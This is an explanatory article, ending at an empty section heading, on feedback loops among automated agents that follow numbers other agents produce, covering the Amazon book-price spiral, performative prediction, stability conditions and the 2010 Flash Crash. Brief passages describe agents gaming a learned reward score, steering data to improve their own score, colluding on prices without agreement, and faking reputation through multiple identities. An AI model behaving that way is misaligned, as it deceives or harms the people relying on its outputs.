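# AI agents whose targets are produced by other automated agents

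## What it means to follow a number that other agents produce

Companies give many automated systems a number to follow or raise. For example, a trading program buys a fixed share of the volume on an exchange, a bidding program aims for a certain return on advertising spending, and a seller's software tracks a rival's price. Often other automated systems help produce that number and also act on it, so the systems' actions move the number, and the change makes them act again. Some of these loops settle within a few rounds, while others grow until a person steps in. The outcome depends on how strongly each system reacts, and in the simplest cases one multiplication can predict it.

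### Two booksellers and the loop gain

In 2011, two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each based their price for a new copy of the same book on the other's price. The book was *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work of developmental biology. The biologist Michael Eisen's lab was looking for a copy and found used ones from $35.54 and new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page for days and worked out the two pricing rules, which he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. UPI (2011) reported the same two factors.

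Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price at the first sighting, $2,198,177.95. Applying the two rules from there gives these prices:

| Rounds after the first sighting | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 3 | $3,530,663 | $4,486,021 |
| 10 | $18,651,741 | $23,698,697 |

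The calculation fits the prices Eisen recorded. The price was $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day, and the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April is about $41 from the price calculated for the tenth round.

Multiplying the two factors gives 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by nearly 27 percent, and they doubled about every three days. This product is the loop gain, the factor by which one full round of the agents' reactions multiplies a small change in the number. A change grows if the loop gain is above one and dies out if it is below one. If bordeebook had instead charged $60 plus half of profnath's price, the loop gain would have been about 0.5, and bordeebook's price would have settled just under $120. A $10 increase would then have shrunk to $5 after one round and $2.50 after two.

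Profnath's discount of 0.17 percent could offset a markup by bordeebook of at most about 0.17 percent. Other common rules give a loop gain of exactly one, so a change neither grows nor fades. *Robo-pricing gone wrong* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report that sellers' software lets them stay, for example, $1 below a rival. If two sellers both use that rule, their prices fall by $2 a round until someone sets a floor.

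A loop gain can also be negative. If a traffic service forecasts an empty road, drivers switch to it and fill it, so a change in the forecast comes back with the opposite sign. The forecast then swings back and forth, and the swings shrink if the gain's absolute value is below one and grow if it is above one.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Accounts differ on who stepped in. Eisen wrote only that somebody noticed, UPI reported Eisen's guess that an Amazon worker had corrected the prices, and Anderson credited profnath (*Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, 2011). Anderson found that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. One of the settings had probably changed, because the old factors would have taken either seller's reset price to about $217 and then about $275. Lowering the price does not by itself lower the gain, so with the old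 factors a copy at $134.97 would pass $23 million again in 51 days.

### When a target is reflexive

An agent here is any automated system, from a fixed rule like profnath's to a language model, that chooses actions to pursue a target. The target is the number someone tells the agent to follow, reach or raise. A jointly produced quantity, such as total trading volume, is a number that depends on the output of several agents. A target is reflexive if it moves in response to the agents that pursue it, and non-reflexive otherwise.

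A loop requires other agents to both produce the number and respond to it. If bordeebook had posted a fixed price of $135, profnath would still have followed a number that another seller produced, but its own price would have gone to $134.77 and stayed there. Thousands of heating controllers respond to outdoor temperature from minute to minute, but they don't form a loop because, for practical purposes, none of them produces it. Someone who notices that a number comes from other agents can easily forget to check whether those agents also respond to it.

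Reflexivity is a matter of degree. A target can be harmless when one agent in ten thousand follows it and dangerous when half of them do, even if nobody has changed the target or the agents.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input and either amplifies or dampens its behaviour. It gives the 2010 flash crash in US markets as one of the best-known historical examples among automated agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes market and reputation signals on which many agents act independently, so that each agent's action becomes part of the signal the next one reads. The report concludes that an organisation can vet its own agents rigorously and still be harmed through a signal those agents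 read. The experiments it cites alongside this conclusion involve poisoned tools and training data rather than market signals, so the booksellers are better evidence for the loop itself.

### Failures that resemble a loop

Goodhart's law is about proxies, measures that stand in for a goal. Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control, as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). This can happen with only one agent. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will miss better players who are shorter, whatever other coaches do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example with a language model, where a learned score is higher for long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting hard on that score yields longer answers that are no better.

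David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures of proxy measures into four kinds, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional kind, the proxy differs from the goal. In the extremal kind, the relationship between them changes at extreme values. In the causal kind, the two are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. In the adversarial kind, someone games the proxy. The amount of harm depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, as in a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with worse results among the top-scoring options.

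To tell Goodhart's law from a loop, take the other agents away. The coach's mistake remains. The book's price stops rising.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extended the classification to several agents, with five classes: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimisation, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. Accidental steering, the class closest to the loop, happens when several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In one of Manheim's toy models, the measure and the goal agree up to a threshold, beyond which increasing the measure harms the goal. If the threshold is 10 and four agents each add 3, no agent crosses it alone, but their combined total of 12 does.

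Manheim discusses Eisen's booksellers under this heading, but they fit it only loosely. The agents in the toy models add their shares without seeing the total, so none of them reacts to it. Overfishing by fleets that see only their own waters works the same way. The book's price reached $23 million because each seller's pricing rule repeatedly reacted to the other's price. A designer who only adds up the agents' separate effects would find problems like overfishing but miss feedback loops like the one between the booksellers.

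Deliberate manipulation requires an opponent who gains from misleading others, as in the failures Manheim calls adversarial optimisation, spoofing and goal co-option. For example, a trader posts orders, planning to cancel them quickly, to lure others into buying. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers several identities and has them vouch for each other, so that a reputation score counts one party as many. The booksellers' price spiral arose without such an opponent, but one could have exploited it. Eisen could predict both prices to the fifth significant digit and began to think about how to use that. Manheim notes that readers of Eisen's post suggested manipulating such pricing rules to get discounts. A manipulator who knows how much a feedback loop multiplies a number each round can therefore also start the loop deliberately.

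Herding on shared news can be hard to tell apart from a feedback loop using records alone. Suppose a thousand delivery agents leave the same road at once because they all read the same storm warning. Their moving does not affect the storm, but if they then react to the jam they have caused on another road, a loop has begun. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), on election prediction markets, points out that donors, news organisations and political operatives respond to polls, debates and market prices at the same time. To isolate the effect of the price, a researcher needs an event that shifts the price without changing the fundamentals, or a structural model that the field does not yet have. The paper also says that a high price does not make a candidate win, but can alter behaviour in ways that make a win more likely.

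Open collusion is based on an agreement, as when two booksellers write to each other and settle on $130 a copy, both expecting to profit. Nothing in Eisen's account suggests an agreement between profnath and bordeebook, and neither was going to sell a book at $23 million. Collusion is harder to distinguish when the software adapts. Reid and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for agents of different owners that converge on coordinated behaviour which the surrounding rules exist to prevent. Agents could do this by following each other's prices, without exchanging messages. In that case, prices that settle may be worse for buyers than prices that visibly keep rising.

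### From the self-fulfilling prophecy to reflexivity

The underlying idea is older than the software, and its best-known name comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton describes a solvent bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent, queue to withdraw their money, and so ruin it. For him, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief and leads people to act in ways that make it true. In a footnote he names the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail. He thought the pattern was unique to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

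Economists had a related worry about whether a published forecast could ever be right. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing a forecast would make it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that it need not. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) restate the argument in *Performative Prediction*. Put forecasts and outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R(x) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast x. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals forecast, so at least one forecast would come true if published. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) objects that this showed only that accuracy was possible. The objection matters for loops, because a consistent point can exist even when every round leads away from it. The booksellers' rules were consistent with each other at a price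 of zero, but prices climbed from any starting point above zero.

The investor George Soros went further than either Merton or the economists. In *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle*, Soros (2014) argues that participants' views of a situation are never fully right (fallibility) and that these views change the situation through the participants' actions (reflexivity). Thinking has a cognitive function, to understand the world, and a manipulative function, to change it. Each function depends on something the other is changing, so neither has a fixed starting point. Negative feedback brings views closer to the facts, while positive feedback moves the two further apart, though not forever. Soros concludes that markets may move away from equilibrium as easily as toward it, and that economists who treat equilibrium as the normal state have mistaken an extreme case for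 the rule.

Soros confines reflexivity to situations with thinking participants, and asks but does not settle whether a computerised stock-trading program counts as one. A target can be reflexive whether or not the program following it thinks. Profnath's software needed no view of what a book on flies was worth, because two fixed multipliers were enough to make its target reflexive.

### The order of work for someone setting a target

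Someone who sets a target can first find out which agents produce the number and which of those agents react to it. They can then calculate the loop gain, which takes one multiplication for two agents and a table of mutual influences for many. They then need to compare the result with loops that have already failed, because agents' reactions in a bad week can be stronger than the ones used in the calculation.

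The better target is usually a number that the other agents cannot change. If profnath had a copy of the book in stock, it could have based its price on what it had paid for it. Bordeebook may not have had that option. Eisen's preferred explanation, a guess, is that bordeebook did not own the book and would have bought profnath's copy to fill an order. If so, profnath's price was bordeebook's cost, and bordeebook had to follow it.

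An agent that learns also needs to be trained so that it gains nothing by influencing the number used to score it. Any feedback loop that remains needs a limit, such as a price ceiling. Eisen observed that neither bookseller's software had a sanity check on its prices. Finally, the agent should be tested against copies of the agents it will meet before it is deployed. Working through two rounds of the booksellers' pricing on paper would have shown the price rising 27 percent each round.

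## Tracing who moves the number and whether the loop settles

Suppose a hotel owner tells a pricing agent to stay 5 percent below the city's average room rate, which a data service publishes every morning. Other hotels' agents read the same average, and all the hotels' rates go into the next morning's average. The owner wants to know whether this loop settles.

### Producers, readers and delays

The owner can start with a table that lists each producer, its share of the rooms, and how much it changes its own rate when the average rises by $1. The figures here are invented.

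| Producer | Share of rooms | Change in its rate per $1 rise in the average | Share × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's hotel | 10% | $0.95 | 0.095 |
| Chain that matches the average | 30% | $1.00 | 0.300 |
| Chain that stays 5 percent above it | 20% | $1.05 | 0.210 |
| Independent hotels that ignore it | 25% | $0 | 0 |
| Hotels with year-long contracts | 15% | $0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.605, which is the loop gain. A one-off change in the average therefore shrinks by about 40 percent every morning. If new contracts instead lift the average by $10 for the whole year, the hotels that follow it add $6.05 the next morning, $3.66 the morning after, and so on, until the average is about $25 higher, which is $10 divided by one minus the loop gain.

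The same calculation gives the number of hotels that can follow the average before rates stop settling. If the independent hotels buy software that matches the average, the gain rises to 0.855 and the initial $10 change grows to $69. If the contract hotels then switch to setting rates 5 percent above the average, the gain reaches 1.01 and rates no longer settle.

Shares are usually easy to look up. Finding out who reads the number takes more work, but contracts, product manuals and timestamps can help. A hotel that changes its rate minutes after the average comes out, for example, is probably reading it. The table should also include people who react, and the direction of each reaction. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, contrast two hospital models. One predicts which patients will return soon after discharge, and a high score prompts follow-up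 care that keeps them from returning, which works against the prediction. The other predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction is confirmed. Reactions that push against the number get a negative entry, as when a hotel cuts its rate because the average rises.

The owner should also note how long each reader takes to react. A person has time to step in when a number grows by 27 percent a day, as the booksellers' prices did, but not when it grows that much every second. Delay can also turn a settling loop into a growing one. Suppose a navigation service counts 100 cars too many on one road and moves 120 away. The road is then 20 cars short, and after the next correction it has 4 too many, so the error quickly shrinks toward zero. If each correction instead uses the count from one round earlier, the error goes 100,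 −20, −140, −116, 52, 191, and the swings keep growing. As Fybish and Susnjak note, a loop's effects may become visible only after a model has run for some time, so a quiet first month is weak evidence that the loop will settle.

When agents are built on the same model, errors in estimating their reactions add up instead of canceling. Suppose twenty hotels, each with 3 percent of the rooms, react by about $1 per $1, but the owner's estimate for any one of them could easily be off by $0.50. If the hotels use unrelated software, the errors mostly cancel, and together the hotels contribute 0.60 to the gain, give or take 0.07. If they all use one model, the margin is 0.30. The rest of the city adds another 0.25, bringing the estimated gain to 0.85. The actual gain is very unlikely to reach one if the software is unrelated, but could easily reach it if the hotels share a model. A single update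 to that model could also change all twenty reactions overnight. The owner should therefore enter hotels that share a model as one agent, here with 60 percent of the rooms.

### Measuring the responses

Past records are a poor guide to who reacts to whom, because shared news, such as a festival coming to town, can move every hotel's rate at once. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give such common shocks as the reason estimating these links is a causal problem. Records can also leave out the cases that matter, as when a lender sees repayments only on the loans it approved.

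The owner can avoid this problem by changing the hotel's own rate at random times. A coin toss each Monday could decide whether the hotel charges its normal rate that week or $10 more, with the agent switched off so that it does not follow the average. The coin toss is unrelated to festivals, so apart from chance, any difference between the two sets of weeks comes from the hotel's own change. Because the hotel has 10 percent of the rooms, charging $10 more directly raises the average by $1. The average ends the week $1 higher if nobody reacts and $2.04 higher if the two chains react as in the table. One minus 1/2.04 gives the chains' share of the loop gain, 0.51, and adding the hotel's own 0.095 gives 0.605 again. A week is long enough because less than 1 percent of the chains' reaction remains after seven rounds.

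Noise is the main obstacle. If the average normally varies by about $6 from week to week, a year of coin tosses leaves a standard error of about $1.70, which is too large to distinguish a $1 effect from a $2 effect. A company that runs the same test in thirty cities that vary independently could reduce that error to about $0.30. It would still learn only how others react to a $10 change in ordinary weeks.

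Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a general measure of this kind. Performative power is a firm's ability to change the behaviour of the people or firms that deal with it. Let z(u) be participant u's data now, and let z_f(u) be the data u would produce if the firm took action f. The power is

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

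where dist is any chosen measure of distance and E is the expected value. In words, one takes each possible action, works out how far it would move the average participant, and keeps the largest result. For a navigation service, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, it is how much the service can shift traffic by changing its published forecasts. An investigator does not need to know the firm's goals or how its market works. Since P is a maximum over actions, testing a single action, such as the $10 increase, gives a lower bound.

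Existing studies are sometimes enough to put a lower bound on a platform's power. If a platform can swap the top two items on a page, its power is at least as large as the effect of the swap, and researchers have often measured how an item's position affects clicks. Hardt and colleagues derive lower bounds this way, assuming that what one viewer sees does not affect what another does. Agents that react to each other break this assumption, so a one-round measurement would miss the effects in later rounds.

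Hardt and colleagues prove that steering people, rather than just predicting them, can reduce a single firm's loss by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's power and L is how fast the loss changes with the data. If P is close to zero, the firm may as well treat the data as given. But the powers of firms that act together add up. In one of their models, many identical firms share a population equally. Each firm's power shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows, but if they collude, together they have the power of a monopoly. Agents that run the same model could move the number together in a similar way without any agreement.

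Performative power covers only an agent's effect on others, so high power alone does not mean that there is a loop.

### One agent and its own data

In the simplest loop, one agent learns from data it has influenced. Juan Perdomo and three co-authors set out the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and the later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner builds on it. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, which changes the interest rates and the data again. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model.

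Three quantities determine whether repeated retraining settles. Sensitivity, ε, is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance the data points must move to turn one set into the other. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and therefore how strongly a shift in the data can pull on the best model. Curvature, γ, is how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less the best model moves when the data shift.

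Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/γ, where ε is sensitivity, β is smoothness, and γ is curvature. This factor is an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is below one, retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point.

For a bank that predicts one average default rate and minimises squared error, β and γ are equal, so the limit is ε. Suppose 3 percent of customers would default regardless of the forecast, and each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.4 points to the actual rate. A forecast of 3 percent then leads to 4.2 percent defaulting. Repeated retraining raises the forecast to 4.2, 4.68 and 4.87 percent, and it settles at 5 percent, where the forecast is correct.

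If the loss has too little curvature, retraining may never settle, even when the data hardly react to the model. In one of the paper's examples, the loss is a straight line and the model's setting can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Any slope makes one end of the range the best choice, and that choice reverses the slope, so retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity. An agent told to get as much as possible of something, with no increasing penalty for each extra unit, has a straight-line loss like this.

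Cut-offs cause similar trouble. In another example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. No forecast is stable, and repeated retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that cut-offs are common. Schools, for example, often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and data from Wisconsin show a jump in the actual chance of graduating at the threshold. If a hotel's agent switches to high-season rates when the city average passes $200, the average jumps in the same way at $200, and a test at $150 would not detect it.

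### Many agents and the reflexivity matrix

The hotels' loop gain was a simple sum because every agent read the same number. When agents react to particular other agents, the owner needs a table with a row and a column for each agent. Mahrous and Di Pietro, computer scientists at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, published a general method for this in October 2026.

In the model, every agent chooses an action, and the actions together produce the data that all the agents learn from. Each round, every agent switches to the action that would have been best for the latest data. Let a_ij be the most that a one-unit change in agent j's action can alter the slope of agent i's loss, and let μ_i be the curvature of that loss. The same change then moves agent i's best action by at most a_ij/μ_i. These ratios are the entries of the reflexivity matrix. The hotels are a special case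 in which each entry is the reader's response times the other producer's share.

Suppose agent B reacts to A, C reacts to B, and A reacts to C:

| | Change by A | Change by B | Change by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Effect on B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

If A raises its output by 10, B adds 6, C adds 5.4, and A then adds 8.1. One trip round the loop multiplies a change by 0.6 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.81. The trip takes three rounds, so the growth factor per round is the cube root of 0.81, or about 0.93. This is the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor under repeated application. Because it is below 1, the loop settles, even though the link from C to A multiplies changes by 1.5. If that link rises to 2, the product becomes 1.08 and the radius about 1.03, so changes grow.

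A small side link can make the system unstable too. If C also reacts to A with a strength of 0.3 and the other links keep their original values, the radius rises from 0.93 to about 1.09. Someone who traced only the main loop would miss this and call the system safe.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that a radius below one is enough for the agents to settle. They compare two histories of the same system and list the gap between them for each agent. After every round, the new gaps are no larger than the matrix times the old ones. Repeatedly multiplying any list of numbers by a matrix with a radius below one shrinks it toward zero, so all histories converge to the same point, the only performatively stable one. The total loss from being away from that point stays below a fixed limit however long the agents run. The proof assumes that every agent's loss is curved, that the agents find their exact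 best actions, and that the links do not change.

For a radius above one, they prove a narrower result. They construct a family of systems whose stable outcome lies far to one side or the other, depending on a hidden fact about which each agent sees only a noisy signal. The proof covers a limited number of rounds, about 16 for a radius of 1.03. During those rounds, no learning method can reliably tell the two cases apart, even if the agents pool their signals. Wrong guesses add about the same loss each round, so the agents' total loss grows in proportion to time over that period. This shows that no guarantee can hold for every system with a radius above one, but some of those systems may still settle.

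One reason is that the matrix records the size of each reaction but not its direction. Suppose half of a city's hotels raise their rates by $1.20 for each $1 rise in the average, and the other half cut theirs by $1. The reactions nearly cancel, so the true loop gain is 0.1, but the matrix has a radius of 1.1. In the three-agent example, the links are exact and nothing cancels, so a radius of 1.03 does mean growth.

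An earlier test gives even more false alarms. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining settles if the square root of the sum of every agent's squared εβ/γ is below one. In a ring of nine agents, each reacting only to the one before it with a strength of 0.5, this number is √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, which gives no guarantee. But the spectral radius is 0.5, and a change that travels all the way round the ring comes back at about 0.2 percent of its original size. Adding more such agents to the ring raises the test's number without changing the spectral radius.

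Even when the radius is below one, a change can grow large before it dies out. If four agents form a one-way chain in which each link triples a change, a $1 change by the first becomes $27 at the last and then disappears. The radius is zero because no change feeds back to an earlier agent, but $27 may be enough to cause harm. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated a system of 100 agents with a radius of 0.5 in which gaps also grew before they shrank.

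Settling also slows down sharply near the threshold. Shrinking a gap to a thousandth of its size takes about 10 rounds at a radius of 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and 687 at 0.99. Small retraining errors also build up more near the threshold. If gaps shrink by half each round, a constant error can leave the agents up to 2 times that error away from the stable point. If 0.93 of the gap remains after each round, the distance can be up to about 15 times the error. An owner would therefore want a radius well below one, especially since the links are estimates. Nobody has yet tested whether radii estimated from real systems predict which ones become unstable, and Mahrous and Di Pietro leave this to future work.

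### Learning speed, chaos and stable averages

Learning agents often move only part of the way to their best action each round, by a step that depends on their learning rate. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied agents that all predict the same outcome, while their predictions push that outcome in the opposite direction. If each agent's influence, such as a hedge fund's capital, is fixed and the learning rates are small enough, the agents converge on the stable point.

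For any learning rate that the agents share, however small, there is a total influence beyond which their behaviour can become chaotic. Chaotic here means that there are infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. In one simulation, with a stable prediction of 0.7, a total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, the predictions jumped about for all 100 rounds.

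The cause is overshooting. According to Piliouras and Yu's update formula, one round multiplies a small gap near 0.7 by −2.15. In that setting, gaps shrink only if the learning rate is below about 0.48 divided by one plus the total influence, a limit of 0.032 here. When the number of equally influential agents doubles, each has to learn at about half the speed. A learning rate that was safe at launch can therefore become unsafe just because other agents have joined.

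Farina and Perdomo's result seems to suggest the opposite. An agent's regret is its total loss minus what the best single fixed choice would have lost in hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero, as it does for ordinary gradient descent with shrinking steps. Farina and Perdomo prove that if every agent is such a learner and losses are bounded, the mixture of the agents' past choices becomes performatively stable. This holds for any number of agents and any strength of reaction, even with cut-offs. In the example where retraining on the latest outcome gives 1, 0, 1, 0, retraining on all past outcomes brings the forecast ever closer to one half.

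The mixture, however, is an average over past rounds. It is stable in the sense that no agent could have done better over the whole period with one fixed choice. The agents' current choices can keep swinging, so this stability helps little if the swings cause the harm. The theorem does not cover the booksellers' rules, because they were fixed multipliers that did not adjust in response to losses.

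*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method for a single learner to reach a stable mixture with far fewer deployments. The number of deployments grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, which matters to a platform that can release only a few dozen models a year. If εβ/γ is at most one, the average of the models in the mixture is also a stable model. If εβ/γ is clearly above one, finding a single stable model is computationally hard in general.

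### Stable outcomes that are bad for everyone

An outcome is stable when no agent would change its choice given the current data, but it can still be one that nobody wants. Suppose two shuttle companies serve the same route, and each has an agent that sets its number of daily runs. Passengers come only if the service is frequent, so each run earns $4 times the companies' combined number of runs. Making n runs costs a company $5n². If each company makes 10 runs, the most its buses can manage, each run earns $80 and each company makes $800 − $500 = $300 a day.

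Each agent takes the $80 as given and calculates that 8 runs would be best. When both cut to 8, a run earns only $64, so the best number appears to be 6.4 runs on average, and then 5.1. The spectral radius is 0.8, so the system passes the test and settles smoothly at zero runs. The companies then earn nothing and the passengers have no shuttle. Each step was the best response to the latest data, but the loss occurred because neither agent accounted for fewer runs putting passengers off.

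Narang and colleagues describe the missing part in general terms. A change in an agent's choice affects its loss both directly and by changing the data the agent will face. A performatively stable outcome accounts only for the direct effect, while a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its choice alone, accounts for both. If the shuttle agents counted both effects, they would raise the number of runs from any positive starting point until they reached 10 each, so in this case the growing loop is the good one.

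In other cases an agent that counts its own influence makes things worse. Hardt and colleagues describe a platform that recommends addictive content because it makes viewers' behaviour more profitable. A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how steering can improve a score at the expense of accuracy. In their example, the forecast slightly shifts the coin's bias. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75 percent chance of heads and is exactly right. Another model predicts 83 percent when the true figure is 77, yet its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its forecast makes the coin more predictable.

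Stable and optimal models lie close together when the data react only weakly, and Perdomo and colleagues give an upper limit on the distance that shrinks with the sensitivity. But the gap can be as large as possible well before the loop becomes unstable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst available choice whenever the sensitivity is between half the stability threshold and the threshold itself. Narang and colleagues leave open how far stable outcomes for several agents fall short of the best joint outcome. Someone who has found a radius below one should therefore also work out where the agents will settle and compare that with the outcomes at other settings. For the shuttles, this means comparing $0 with $300 a day.

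## Trading orders tied to market volume

An investment fund that sells a very large holding all at once drives the price down before it has finished, so funds use software that splits a large order into many small ones. *Effective Trade Execution* (Cesari, Marzo and Zagaglia, 2012) lists the percentage-of-volume algorithm among the main types. The fund sets a participation rate, the share of total market volume that the algorithm has to make up. At a rate of 9 percent, the algorithm sells 9 of every 100 contracts traded, so it speeds up when the market is busy and slows down when it is quiet. Other algorithms follow a fixed timetable instead.

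A fund might choose a volume target because a busy market can usually absorb more selling. But the algorithm's own sales count towards the volume it follows, and so do those of every other agent with the same kind of target.

### How agents with volume targets speed each other up

Suppose other traders exchange N contracts a minute among themselves, and a group of agents is selling with a combined participation rate of P. Total volume V is then N plus the agents' sales, which are P × V:

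V = N + PV, and therefore V = N / (1 − P).

If N is 1,000, the formula gives these results:

| Agents selling | Combined rate P | Total volume per minute | Sales per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 9% | 0.09 | 1,099 | 99 |
| One at 20% | 0.20 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Three at 20% | 0.60 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Four at 20% | 0.80 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Five at 20% | 1.00 | No finite answer | No finite answer |

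An agent set to sell at 20 percent of market volume sells twice as fast when two others with the same target join it, and four times as fast when three do. Five such agents would have to make up the entire volume, which is impossible while other traders are still trading with each other.

In practice the agents follow volume that has already occurred. If they use the previous minute's volume, each minute's volume is N plus P times that figure, so the loop gain is P. With three agents at 20 percent, volume goes from 1,000 to 1,600, 1,960 and 2,176, and levels off at 2,500. With five, volume rises by 1,000 every minute until one of the orders is complete or the buyers run out. With six, the gain is 1.2, so each increase is larger than the one before.

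Lehalle (2013), then head of quantitative research at a large broker, describes a rate of 20 percent as usual in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process*. A fund that chooses 20 percent cannot see how many others have done the same, so it does not know P. A broker that runs such orders for several clients can at least add those orders up.

The formula assumes that the agents do not trade with each other. A contract traded between a buying agent and a selling agent counts towards both agents' quotas but adds only one to the volume. If half of the five agents' trading is with each other, volume settles at 4,000 contracts a minute, with each agent trading 800. The formula fits best on a day when bad news has all the agents selling, because they then cannot trade with each other.

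The calculation also assumes that other traders do not react. In a real market, whoever buys a contract may resell it within seconds, and each resale adds to the volume. If each contract the agents sell leads to k further contracts being traded, the loop gain becomes P × (1 + k). At 9 percent, the gain passes one when k exceeds about ten, and at 20 percent, when k exceeds four. With three agents at 20 percent each, it reaches one when every three contracts they sell lead to two more being traded.

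### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what traders call the Flash Crash. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report at length and analyses every trade in the futures market where the staffs said the crash began.

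At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The press named the company as Waddell & Reed. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the market was already under stress that day because of the European debt crisis.

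At first there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, firms that use software to trade many times a second and rarely hold much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the futures and sold the matching shares. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the high-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They also passed contracts among themselves, which the regulators compared to hot potato. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total, while their holding changed by only about 200. As volume rose, the fund's algorithm sent more sell orders.

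By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price, which had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, steadied and then rose 6.4 percent in the next 23. Some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

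Volume was a poor guide to the number of willing buyers. During the price fall it was eight times its usual level, yet by the end almost no buy orders were left. A contract that ten traders pass along in a few seconds adds ten to the volume, even if none of them wants to keep it.

The same company had sold a similar amount in a single day within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several algorithms that used price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took less than 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the volume target, because the market was calmer the first time and people made some of the decisions.

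On the three days before the crash, traders exchanged about 4,600 contracts a minute at the same time of day. At that volume, a 9 percent target would have led to sales of about 455 contracts a minute, and the order would have taken two and three-quarter hours. It took 20 minutes because of the heavier volume that afternoon, not because the company had chosen that speed.

### Whether the loop could grow by itself

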